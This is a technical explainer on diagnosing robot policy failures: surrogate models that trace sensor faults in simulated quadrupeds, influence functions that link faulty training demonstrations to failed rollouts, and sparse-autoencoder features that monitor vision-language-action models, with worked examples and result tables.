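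action = gait(φ, v) + correction

where φ is the *phase*, the fraction of the stride completed, and v is the commanded speed. The gait is a repeating curve made of sine and cosine waves. The surrogate limits the correction to 0.15 in either direction. Before this limit, the correction is a baseline for the current phase plus one contribution from each of 57 inputs. Input i contributes

cᵢ = zᵢ × [aᵢ + aᵢˢ sin(2πφ) + aᵢᶜ cos(2πφ)]

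Here zᵢ is the reading's distance from its average, in standard deviations, and the three a's are fitted numbers that also depend on the speed. The sine and cosine make the reading's weight vary over the stride. If the a's are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, a reading two standard deviations above average contributes 0.06 a quarter of the way through the stride and 0.02 three quarters of the way through.

The team fitted the gait to 64,000 recorded decisions, then fitted the corrections to the remaining error. To cover more varied states, they added 32,000 decisions from runs in which the policy and the surrogate took turns controlling the robot. In the fault tests, the policy chose every action, and the team used the surrogate only for diagnosis.

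### Splitting an abnormal correction among the sensors

Ziegler and colleagues used fault-free runs to measure normal corrections. They divided the stride into twenty equal phases and calculated the average and standard deviation of each joint's correction in each phase, as well as each input's average contribution. The monitor flags a joint whenever its correction is more than two standard deviations from the average for that phase.

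In the following invented example, the standard deviation is 0.02 for both joints.

| | Joint 1: normal | Joint 1: now | Joint 2: normal | Joint 2: now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh sensor | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 |
| Gyroscope | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 |
| Gravity direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03 |
| Baseline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
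| Total correction | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.01 | |

Joint 1's correction is 0.08 too high and joint 2's is 0.05 too low, so the monitor flags both. A sensor gains points for pushing a flagged correction further in its abnormal direction and loses points for pushing it back. In general, the score of a sensor is

Σ (c − c̄) × sign(r − r̄)

where c is an input's contribution, r is the joint's correction, and the bars mark the normal averages. The sum covers all flagged joints and moments, and all of the sensor's inputs. The monitor ranks 34 sensors this way and suspects the one with the highest score, here the thigh sensor.

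When Ziegler and colleagues added a constant offset of 0.3 to the Go2's rear-left thigh sensor, that sensor accounted for 49 percent of the abnormal correction over 16 runs.

The simpler method of suspecting the sensor with the most unusual reading identified only 8 of 37 faults when the team tested it. One false reading changes how the robot moves, so its working sensors soon give unusual readings too. A shove also causes unusual readings, even when no sensor is broken.

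### Correcting the reading

If the suspect sensor's reading normally varies a lot over the stride, the monitor replaces it with the normal average for the current phase. With this repair, the robot with the faulty thigh sensor walked in all 16 new episodes, compared with 3 of 16 without it.

For a steadier sensor, the monitor estimates the error and subtracts it. At each step, the new estimate is 99 percent of the old one plus 1 percent of the reading's current difference from normal. If the error is constant, the estimate reaches 63 percent of it after 2 seconds and 95 percent after 6. For foot contacts, the monitor substitutes a fixed value.

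The drawback of these repairs is that the policy no longer receives full information from that sensor. If the monitor wrongly flagged the gravity sensor while the robot was standing on a real slope, the repair would remove evidence of the slope from the policy's input.

### Results on the Go2

Each test episode lasted 20 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second. An episode counted as walking if the robot stayed up and its average forward and sideways velocities were each within 0.125 metres per second of the command. The 37 faults included offsets, stuck readings, slow drift and dropouts.

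In the offline version, the monitor diagnosed each fault from 16 recorded runs and did not have to detect whether a fault was present. Ziegler and colleagues then tested the repair in new episodes on 20 of the faults. For each fault, they ran every method from 16 starting situations, with and without a hard push, for a total of 640 episodes per method.

| Basis for the repair | Faults identified (of 37) | Episodes walking (of 640) |
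|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Structured surrogate, offline | 27 | 429 |
| Structured surrogate, online | – | 382 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 277 |
| Policy's gradients | 33 | 408 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 |
| True sensor known | 37 | 451 |

With a perfect diagnosis, this repair rule would have produced 192 additional walking episodes. With offline diagnosis, it produced 170. Most of the remaining failures therefore need a better repair or have a cause other than the sensor, such as a 250-newton push, which can stop even a healthy robot from walking properly.

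The online version has to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within one episode. It waits 5.48 seconds before its first decision, and by then the robot may have fallen or drifted off course. It raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 episodes, nearly always at that first decision. Compared with no repair, 128 more episodes counted as walking, and 5 that had counted as walking no longer did.

No alarms occurred in 64 fault-free episodes, some of which included pushes or sensor noise. The 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 5.7 percent of episodes. Because the episodes are short, that upper limit would mean a false alarm about every six minutes of walking, so a robot that works for hours needs a much longer test.

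### Why accurate imitation is not enough

The boosted trees in the table are a second surrogate, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues gave both surrogates the same data, inputs and gait model. The two were about equally accurate on fault-free runs, where R², the share of the variation in the policy's actions that a surrogate predicts, was 0.9764 for the trees and 0.9766 for the structured surrogate. Yet the trees identified only 5 faults, and repairs based on the trees did not significantly improve walking.

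Earlier work had mainly tested surrogates by how well they imitated the policy. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, reported R² scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for tree-based surrogates, which could also make a simulated robot walk on their own.

Two surrogates can agree on all the healthy data and still disagree about a fault. Suppose that sensors A and B always give the same reading while both work, and that the policy's correction is 0.4 times A. A surrogate that uses 0.4 times A and one that uses 0.4 times B will both imitate the policy perfectly on healthy data, so that data can't show which sensor the policy uses. If A then breaks, the policy's actions change, but the second surrogate attributes none of the change to A.

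Smooth movement creates a similar problem. A joint's last action predicts its next one well, so a surrogate can be accurate while making little use of the sensors. In Acero and Li's trees, the previous actions were usually the most important inputs.

How a prediction is divided among the inputs also matters. For the trees, Ziegler and colleagues used TreeSHAP, which credits each input with the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that the version Ziegler's team used can rank inputs differently for two trees that compute the same function.

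For example, take a tree that outputs 1 if readings A and B are both high and 0 otherwise. In its training data, each reading is high half the time, and both are high 40 percent of the time. The tree checks A first. When both readings are high, TreeSHAP considers two orders:

- With A known first, the expected output rises from 0.4 to 0.8, because B is high in 80 percent of the cases where A is. Adding B raises it to 1.
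- With B known first, the expected output rises only to 0.5, because the method takes the share of cases at the tree's first check and ignores what B implies about A. Adding A raises it to 1.

A's average credit is (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, and B's is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. If the tree checked B first, it would still give the same output as before for every input, but the credits would swap.

Ziegler and colleagues did not establish which of these problems affected their trees. The two surrogates also flagged different moments as abnormal, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of TreeSHAP.

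Other research has found the same gap between predictions and explanations. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate one expert in a simulated taxi task. A model checker confirmed that 82 of them behaved identically over five jobs, but many of these ranked the inputs differently by importance. When the task grew to seven jobs, of five such policies, one always succeeded and two never did.

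*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared tree-based and linear models on 24 datasets, using only cases where the models made the same prediction. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found that language models answering yes-or-no questions agreed more on the answers than on which sentences drove them, though this reversed when both models answered correctly.

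Before using a surrogate for diagnosis, an engineer should therefore introduce known faults and count how many the surrogate identifies. The result may depend on the surrogate's details. Ziegler and colleagues used boosted trees with a different design on two other robots, and repairs based on those trees did improve walking.

### Comparison with the policy's own gradients

An engineer with access to the weights can calculate the policy's *gradient*, which measures how much its actions change when each input changes slightly. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) used gradients to find which sensors a quadruped's policy relies on. Ziegler and colleagues combined the gradient with each reading's distance from normal, so that a sensor scored highly only if its reading was unusual and the policy was sensitive to it.

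On the Go2, gradients identified 33 faults and the structured surrogate identified 27, a difference that could be due to chance. But repairs based on the surrogate led to walking in more episodes (429 against 408), a statistically significant difference. The rankings can differ because the repair test covered only 20 of the 37 faults, and some faults affect walking much more than others.

The ranking reversed on the other two robots, where the team tested repairs for 11 faults.

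| Basis for the repair | Go1: episodes walking (of 352) | ANYmal C: episodes walking (of 352) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 197 | 162 |
| Structured surrogate | 305 | 265 |
| Boosted trees | 266 | 239 |
| Policy's gradients | 319 | 283 |

The structured surrogate still helped a lot on both robots, although it identified only 6 of 13 faults on one and 8 of 13 on the other. Each robot needed its own surrogate, and the team fitted these two without the limit on corrections or the shared-control data used for the Go2's. The reversal could come from the robots or from the change in fitting, so the Go2 result alone does not establish that a surrogate can match access to the weights.

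### Preselected faults and a simulated robot

Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of the 37 faults during development because of how their method had performed on them. Nine of these were among the 20 faults in the repair test. For those nine, offline repair raised the share of walking episodes from 32 to 76 percent. For the other eleven, the share rose from 47 to 60 percent, which is a better guide to how the method might perform on new faults. Three quarters of the total improvement came from the nine preselected faults.

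The monitor marks the start of each stride when the front-left foot touches the ground, so a fault in that foot's contact sensor can distort its estimate of the phase. Such faults did little harm in these tests, and the repair did not help. In 96 episodes with these faults, the robot walked 71 times with repair and 76 times without.

All of this evidence comes from one policy in simulation, with one faulty sensor at a time. The normal averages came from the simulator, and the online monitor was given information about whether there would be sensor noise. On a real robot, worn joints or soft ground could shift the normal values.

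*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a different monitor on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The monitor learned normal sensor readings in simulation, and its alarm thresholds were set from three minutes of normal walking on the real robot. It detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs, which included pushes, extra loads and motor failures as well as sensor noise. It raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs, during a demanding ten-minute walk. For 16 of the failures, a language model received the monitor's evidence and a camera image and chose among 21 possible causes. Its first choice was correct for 12 of them. RAPT can stop the robot or start a controlled fall, but it does not correct the faulty input so that the robot can keep walking.

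## Tracing failures to training demonstrations

A policy can fail because a broken sensor gives it false information or because it learned the wrong behaviour. If it learned by imitation, that behaviour may come from its training data. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task and a network learns to reproduce their recorded actions, including the bad ones.

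In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) planted a fault in 64 of 80 demonstrations of a simulated task where a robot arm carries a bowl to a plate. In those 64, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. A policy trained on all 80 demonstrations succeeded in 3.3 percent of runs, while one trained on only the 16 good ones succeeded in 93.3 percent.

The most direct way to test whether a demonstration is harmful is to remove it, retrain the policy and see what changes. Doing this for every demonstration takes too long with a large network. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

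### The influence formula

The influence of a training example z on some quantity f is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

- θ is the list of the policy's weights.
- ℓ(z, θ) is the policy's error on the example. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, gives the change in that error as each weight changes.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. It measures how sharply the error curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into a movement of the weights, which is small in directions where the error rises steeply.
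- ∇f gives the change in the quantity of interest as each weight changes. The ᵀ means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

An example's influence is the rate at which f changes as the example's weight in training increases. Each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n in the average error, so removing one changes f by about −1/n times its influence.

Suppose four people drive the delivery cart on a wet floor and start braking 1, 1, 1 and 5 metres from an obstacle. The policy has a single adjustable number, the braking distance θ. The average squared error, (θ − z)², is smallest at the mean, 2 metres. For the last demonstration, the gradient of the error is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. The second derivative is 2, and ∇f is 1 because the quantity of interest is θ itself. The influence is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3, so the estimated effect of removing the demonstration is −3/4, giving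 a predicted braking distance of 1.25 metres. Refitting the policy to the other three demonstrations gives 1 metre.

The estimate is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and removing one of four demonstrations is a large change. With 100 demonstrations, the estimate for removing one would be only 1 percent too small. But if an engineer removed half of them at once and added up the individual estimates, the total would be half the true change.

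A demonstration with a large influence isn't necessarily bad. At 2 metres per second the cart needs 2.5 metres to stop on a wet floor, so a policy that brakes at 2 metres causes a collision. The unusual demonstration, which brakes earlier, is the only safe one, and removing it makes the policy worse. To tell helpful demonstrations from harmful ones, the engineer has to connect them to what happens when the robot runs.

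### Linking demonstrations to success and failure

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) made this connection by setting f to the policy's expected result over whole rollouts instead of a prediction error. They counted a success as +1 and a failure as −1.

The result of a rollout also depends on the physics of the robot and the objects, for which the team had no formula. They avoided the problem with a standard step from reinforcement learning. The probability of a rollout is a product of two kinds of factor: the probabilities of the policy's actions and the probabilities of the physical outcomes. Only the action probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of the expected result is therefore an average over rollouts of

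result × Σ ∇ log π(a′ | s′)

where π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in state s′. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the policy and record whether each rollout succeeds.
2. For every step of a demonstration and every step of a rollout, estimate how giving the demonstration step more weight would change the log-probability of the rollout's action.
3. Add up these effects for each rollout, multiply the sum by +1 or −1, and average over the rollouts.

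Suppose that giving one demonstration more weight in training would raise the log-probability of the actions by 0.3 in each of two failed rollouts and by 0.1 in a successful one. Ignoring a correction for length, the demonstration's score is (−0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1)/3 = −0.17. Because the score is negative, the demonstration is a candidate for removal.

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights would have 10¹⁴ entries, so CUPID approximates it from compressed gradients. It reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.

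Diffusion policies need another approximation because they generate actions by repeatedly refining random noise, which leaves no simple formula for an action's probability. Agia and colleagues first used the network's training error as a substitute, but the demonstrations with the highest influence scores rarely resembled the rollouts. They then used the squared size of the network's noise prediction, which had matched the effects of retraining better in earlier work on diffusion models. After so many substitutions, the formula alone gives little reason to trust the scores, so the main evidence for them is whether policies improve after retraining on the selected data.

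### A fragile strategy and a misleading background

In simulation, the team used three tasks with 300 demonstrations each, recorded by people of varying skill, and used 100 rollouts to score the demonstrations. The benefit of removing demonstrations depended on the task. For lifting a cube, about 15 percent of the data was enough for the best performance. For fitting a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. For a difficult two-arm task, removing low-scoring demonstrations helped, and a variant that also penalises erratic influence scores outperformed the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the demonstrations.

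The tests on a real robot arm used 25 rollouts to score the demonstrations and 25 more to test each new policy. These tests are more informative about diagnosis because the team built a known problem into each dataset.

In one task, the robot had to put a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the box, and in the other 40 it first picked the box up and moved it in front of the shelf. The team then changed the weight distribution inside the box, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the box looked. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. After retraining on data chosen by CUPID, it succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials. The Wilson interval for the lower figure is 65 to 94 percent, so the improvement is clear even with 25 trials.

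CUPID could work from failures alone because demonstrations of sliding made the failed actions more likely and so received low scores. Methods that gave high scores to consistent demonstrations did badly because sliding looks smoother and varies less. These methods kept too many sliding demonstrations, and the retrained policies still slid the box. The diagnosis also depended on running the robot with the altered box. If sliding had worked in the scoring rollouts, its demonstrations would have received credit for those successes.

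In another task, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The 120 demonstrations contained a misleading correlation.

| Background | Nothing on top: pull horizontally | Book on top: pull vertically |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

The two movements are equally common overall, but 75 percent of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally even though the book was on top, and the book fell. The policy succeeded in 44 percent of trials. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and removing half the data based on these scores raised success to 84 percent.

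A competing method trained a classifier to distinguish states in successful rollouts from states in failed ones. It appeared to identify the book on top as the cause of failure, because failures occurred when a book was there. Removing demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the false correlation.

Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents CUPID as a way to diagnose policies as well as to choose data. But CUPID only ranks demonstrations, so someone still has to watch the low-scoring ones, notice that they share a white background, and confirm the cause by changing only the background. This is easier when the demonstrations differ in a few obvious ways, as they did here. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work.

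### Quality, many tasks and simulated data

Three methods from 2026 adapt influence functions to other kinds of dataset.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, look for good demonstrations by comparing them with a small validation set, usually of ten successful ones. They omit the Hessian and measure how closely the gradient of each demonstration step aligns with that of each validation step. They score each step by its best match alone and average these scores over the demonstration, so a step that closes the gripper is not penalized for differing from steps in which the arm reaches forward.

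Lee and colleagues' dataset for a banana-grasping task contained 60 successful demonstrations and 40 missed grasps. A policy trained on the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations succeeded in 86.7 percent of real trials, compared with 56.7 percent for the best rival method. Averaging over all the validation steps instead of taking the best match gave worse results. They argue that CUPID's sums are unstable for the same reason, but they did not test CUPID itself.

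With many tasks, computation and balance become problems. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with π0, a vision-language-action model with 3.3 billion parameters, on 50 simulated tasks. They estimated that a calculation like CUPID's would take about 8,055 GPU-hours, while theirs took 26. The gradient for a network layer is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, so their method compresses each list separately. It also keeps only the main directions of the Hessian.

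Ranking demonstrations from all tasks together can remove almost all of one task's demonstrations. In a set of six real-robot tasks with 120 demonstrations each, a single ranking kept 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. Xu and colleagues instead rank each demonstration once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on the others, then multiply the two normalised ranks. A policy trained on the two thirds of the data chosen this way succeeded in 68 percent of 150 trials, compared with 60 percent for one trained on all the data and 50 percent for one trained on a random two thirds. The difference between 68 and 60 percent could be due to chance, so the results are much stronger evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters than that less data is better.

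*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects simulated demonstrations to supplement a few real ones and tries to avoid duplicates. Suppose demonstrations A and B each support the same successful rollout with a score of 3, while C supports a different successful rollout with a score of 2.7. CUPID ranks demonstrations individually, so it would choose A and B. TUCO gives C extra credit for supporting a rollout that A does not, so it can choose A and C instead.

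For each of three real tasks, the team had 10 real demonstrations and 1,200 simulated ones, from which each method chose 600. The table gives success rates in 40 trials per task.

| Training data | Inserting a peg | Stacking cubes | Cupcake task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 15% | 35% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Real and all simulated | 17.5% | 40% | 20% | 25.8% |
| Real and random half | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
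| Real and CUPID's half | 75% | 65% | 80% | 73.3% |
| Real and TUCO's half | 82.5% | 75% | 100% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from ranking by influence, which CUPID already does. In transfers between two simulators, avoiding duplicates added only 2.1 percentage points on average. The real-robot scores used only successful rollouts, so CUPID added up influences in the way Lee and colleagues had found unstable. This approach worked well here, so the instability probably depends on the data.

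In all of these studies, selecting data by influence scores worked better than selecting it at random. The results also suggest that data selected with one policy can improve another. Data that Agia and colleagues selected with small diffusion policies improved π0, and data that Xu and colleagues selected with π0 improved its successor, π0.5.

Results from CUPID and ATHENA also show that demonstrations that look good do not always produce good policies. In CUPID's simulated tests, policies trained on the demonstrations it selected performed as well as or better than policies trained on the demonstrations that people rated highest for quality. On ATHENA's real-robot tasks, selecting the shortest demonstrations, on the assumption that faster ones are better, gave a success rate of 47.3 percent, which was lower than that of random selection.

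Bedi found the same mismatch with seven simpler quality measures. The measure that best distinguished good demonstrations from defective ones selected a training set that gave a policy with 13.3 percent success, while a less accurate measure's selection gave one with 90 percent. This experiment was extreme, since each measure kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations and at least 44 of those 60 were defective. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and found that measures based only on the robot's actions missed structural errors. Both papers recommend judging a selection of demonstrations by how well the policy trained on it performs.

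### Errors in the estimates

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which seldom happens with a large network. It also assumes that retraining starts from the finished weights, whereas engineers usually retrain from scratch. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies both assumptions as large sources of error in the estimates. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reviews research reporting that estimates can disagree with the results of actual retraining, and that much of the apparent effect of removing one example comes from randomness in training.

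In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern, to confirm that the full model had learned the pattern from those sentences. They then counted how many of the ten sentences scored as most influential contained it. In the model trained on the most text, the share reached 86 percent for one pattern but was at most 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A standard keyword search found reflexive pronouns every time. For these pronouns, the share was higher in models trained on less text. For facts linking two names, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences contained only one of the names.

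Many of the other sentences were still related to the pattern, and a robot dataset is very different from text. But a demonstration could also receive a high score because it shares a table or a camera angle with the failed run. The robot studies do not rule this out, because their evidence comes from retraining policies after adding or removing large groups of demonstrations, which can improve a policy even if many of the demonstrations were wrongly chosen. To blame one failure on one demonstration, an engineer needs to retrain without it several times, with different random seeds, and compare the results with the effect of removing a random demonstration.

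### Rollouts, weights and data

CUPID's rankings became stable after 25 to 50 rollouts on the two simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the two-armed one. This many is enough because the method only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, not measure each one's effect precisely. Tracing rare failures takes more rollouts. If a robot fails once in 50 runs on average, 25 rollouts have a 60 percent chance of containing no failure to trace. Xu and colleagues list the cost of rollouts on physical robots as a main limitation of their method.

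The engineer also needs the policy's weights and its original training data, which someone who bought the robot may not have. Ziegler's sensor diagnosis needed only the policy's inputs and outputs. Even a developer may have only part of the data. ATHENA ranks the demonstrations used to fine-tune π0 for particular tasks, so it can't trace a fault to the much larger dataset used to pretrain the model.

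### When the demonstration is missing

Influence scores can only rank demonstrations that are in the training set. If the cart brakes late on a wet floor because nobody ever drove it on one, no recording caused the problem, but the method will still rank some demonstration last. An engineer might delete that demonstration and lose useful data.

Imitation makes such gaps likely because, as *Physical AI* explains, demonstrations cover the states people reached, not those the policy reaches through its own mistakes. A skilled operator who always grasps a cup squarely never shows the robot what to do after a crooked grasp. The policy can reproduce every recorded action almost perfectly and still fail after its first small error.

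Selecting demonstrations could also have failed on the box task. CUPID helped because 40 of the 120 demonstrations already showed a method that worked with the altered box. If all 120 had shown sliding, selecting among them would not have taught the robot to pick the box up.

If removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations doesn't help, the data may lack demonstrations the policy needs, or the scores may be wrong. To find out which, an engineer can ask an expert to demonstrate the right actions from the states where the policy failed, then retrain, much as Fremont's team did with new images for TaxiNet. CUPID can rank the new demonstrations once they are recorded, but the engineer has to work out from the failed rollouts which ones to collect.

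## Reading the internal activations of vision-language-action models

Suppose a robot's gripper closes a few centimetres short of a bowl. A recording of the run shows the mistake but not its cause. The policy may have estimated the bowl's position incorrectly, or it may have located the bowl correctly but closed the gripper too early. An engineer might correct a position error with more varied camera images and an early closure with different demonstrations.

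*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method intended to distinguish such faults by reading the network's activations while the robot runs. MIND needs full access to the policy, whereas Ziegler and colleagues diagnosed sensor faults from inputs and outputs alone.

### From activations to features

A vision-language-action model splits its input into *tokens*, which are small patches of the camera image, words of the instruction and parts of the upcoming movement. Each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers.

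A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the quantities again. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

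f = relu(Wx + b), αᵢ = γᵢfᵢ, x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and αᵢ is how strongly the feature is on. W, b, c and the scales γᵢ are fitted numbers, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises features for being on, so most of them end up at exactly zero.

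Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with a toy layer with two activations and six features. While an arm descends towards a black bowl, the features have these values.

| Feature | Name | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| 2 | Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| 3 | Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| 4 | Bowl grasped | 0 |
| 5 | Bowl lifted | 0 |
| 6 | Arm moving down next | 0.5 |

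Suppose features 1, 3 and 6 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is zero. The reconstruction is then 0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, 1.6). The numbers 1.1 and 1.6 mean little by themselves, but the features indicate that the gripper is about to close although it isn't yet near the bowl.

The autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active for a typical token. On one set of tasks, its reconstruction left 22 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained at new starting positions, and a monitor that reads only the features can't detect anything in that remainder.

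### Naming a feature by rule

Training doesn't attach names to features. Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write down what those inputs have in common, but the pattern may not hold for other inputs. Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed a list of possible names, or *concepts*, in advance. Some describe the state of the task, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels each simulated frame with the concepts that are true of it.

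The naming rule uses *precision*, the share of a feature's firings in which the concept is true, and *recall*, the share of the concept's cases in which the feature fires. A feature can take a name if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall. The rule tests four thresholds for what counts as firing, from zero to 30 percent of the feature's highest value.

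For example, suppose feature 3 fires 200 times, and the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases. If the gripper closes 1,000 times in all, "gripper closing next" has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.19, so it qualifies. If the gripper is near the bowl in only 150 of the 200 cases, "gripper near the bowl" has a precision of 0.75 and does not qualify.

The team then tested each name, unchanged, on new episodes. A name holds if it meets the same limits and the feature fires in at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings in any one episode. On each of OpenVLA's three sets of tasks, names for actions held for 15 to 31 features and names for states held for 13 to 28 at new starting positions. Under the same rule, no names held for the network's individual neurons, for random directions or for an untrained copy of the network.

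The feature in the example has very low recall, since it is off in 81 percent of the cases where the gripper is about to close. If it fires, the gripper is probably about to close, but we can infer very little when it stays off.

### Forcing a feature on

A feature's name indicates that the feature and the named concept occur together. To test whether the policy uses a feature to choose its actions, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a simulated run, a form of *steering*. They did this for 14 OpenVLA features, using six to eight starting positions per set of tasks. For four of these features, the table gives the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction.

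| Feature forced on | Normal run | Forced | Other features forced instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up (Object tasks) | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| Move sideways, +y (Goal tasks) | 0% | 97% | 8% |
| Move down (Spatial tasks) | 34% | 68% | 33% |
| Move down (Object tasks) | 35% | 54% | 20% |

For 12 of the 14, forcing raised the share from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. For those 12, forcing other features or a random direction never raised it by more than 8 percentage points. The two weak results both concern downward movement. Forcing together all the features named for that movement raised the share to 100 percent, so the policy seems to represent downward movement with several features.

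On π0.5, the effect was reversed. Forcing on a feature named for movement along +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 percent, while forcing on random features resulted in 48 percent. Forcing on a feature associated with −x, but too imprecisely to be named for it, raised the share of +x steps to 100 percent, and the robot then failed every run. The team found the same reversal in all nine named features it examined and in directions fitted directly to the labels, so it attributes the reversal to the way π0.5 represents actions, not to the autoencoder.

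Ahmed and colleagues argue that a feature's name still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. This is a weaker claim than a name like "+x" suggests, which is that the feature pushes the robot in that direction. A feature can predict an action and still push against it, just as heating is usually on in cold weather but makes a house warmer. Suppressing the "+x" feature to stop a robot drifting in that direction could therefore make the drift worse.

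All of MIND's steering took place in simulation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports changing the behaviour of a physical UR5 robot arm with steering directions found without an autoencoder.

### From features to an alarm

At every step, MIND's monitor records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on, and how often it has recently switched. In the basic version, the failure score s is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. The team fitted the weights to distinguish frames in successful runs from frames after the *failure onset* in failed runs. The failure onset is the earlier of two times: the last time the robot dropped the object, and the step by which 90 percent of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached.

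The alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The threshold is the score at which 5 percent of the successful training runs would cause a false alarm.

Because the score is a sum, its difference from the average successful frame splits exactly into one part for each recorded number z:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

where w is a weight and the bars mark the averages. Here is an invented example for the gripper that closes short of the bowl, using only the share of the last 16 frames in which each feature was on.

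| Feature | Normal | Now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bowl grasped | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Half of the increase comes from the gripper-closing feature. The near-bowl feature never activated, so MIND reports an early decision to close. If the near-bowl feature had been active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, the record would instead suggest a wrong estimate of the bowl's position.

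In a real OpenVLA run on the bowl task, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure onset. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 percent of the evidence and a forward movement for 13 percent. The largest share, 32 percent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which does little to explain what went wrong. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, turned the record into a note that the policy had decided to close the gripper five times. Unlike a model that describes its own actions, the language model receives only the monitor's record.

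The diagnosis of an early closure depends on a feature being inactive, but the naming rule allows features that are inactive most of the time. The policy could have represented the gripper as near the bowl through unnamed features. Before trusting the diagnosis, an engineer should check how often the "near the bowl" features activate in successful runs when the gripper is at the bowl.

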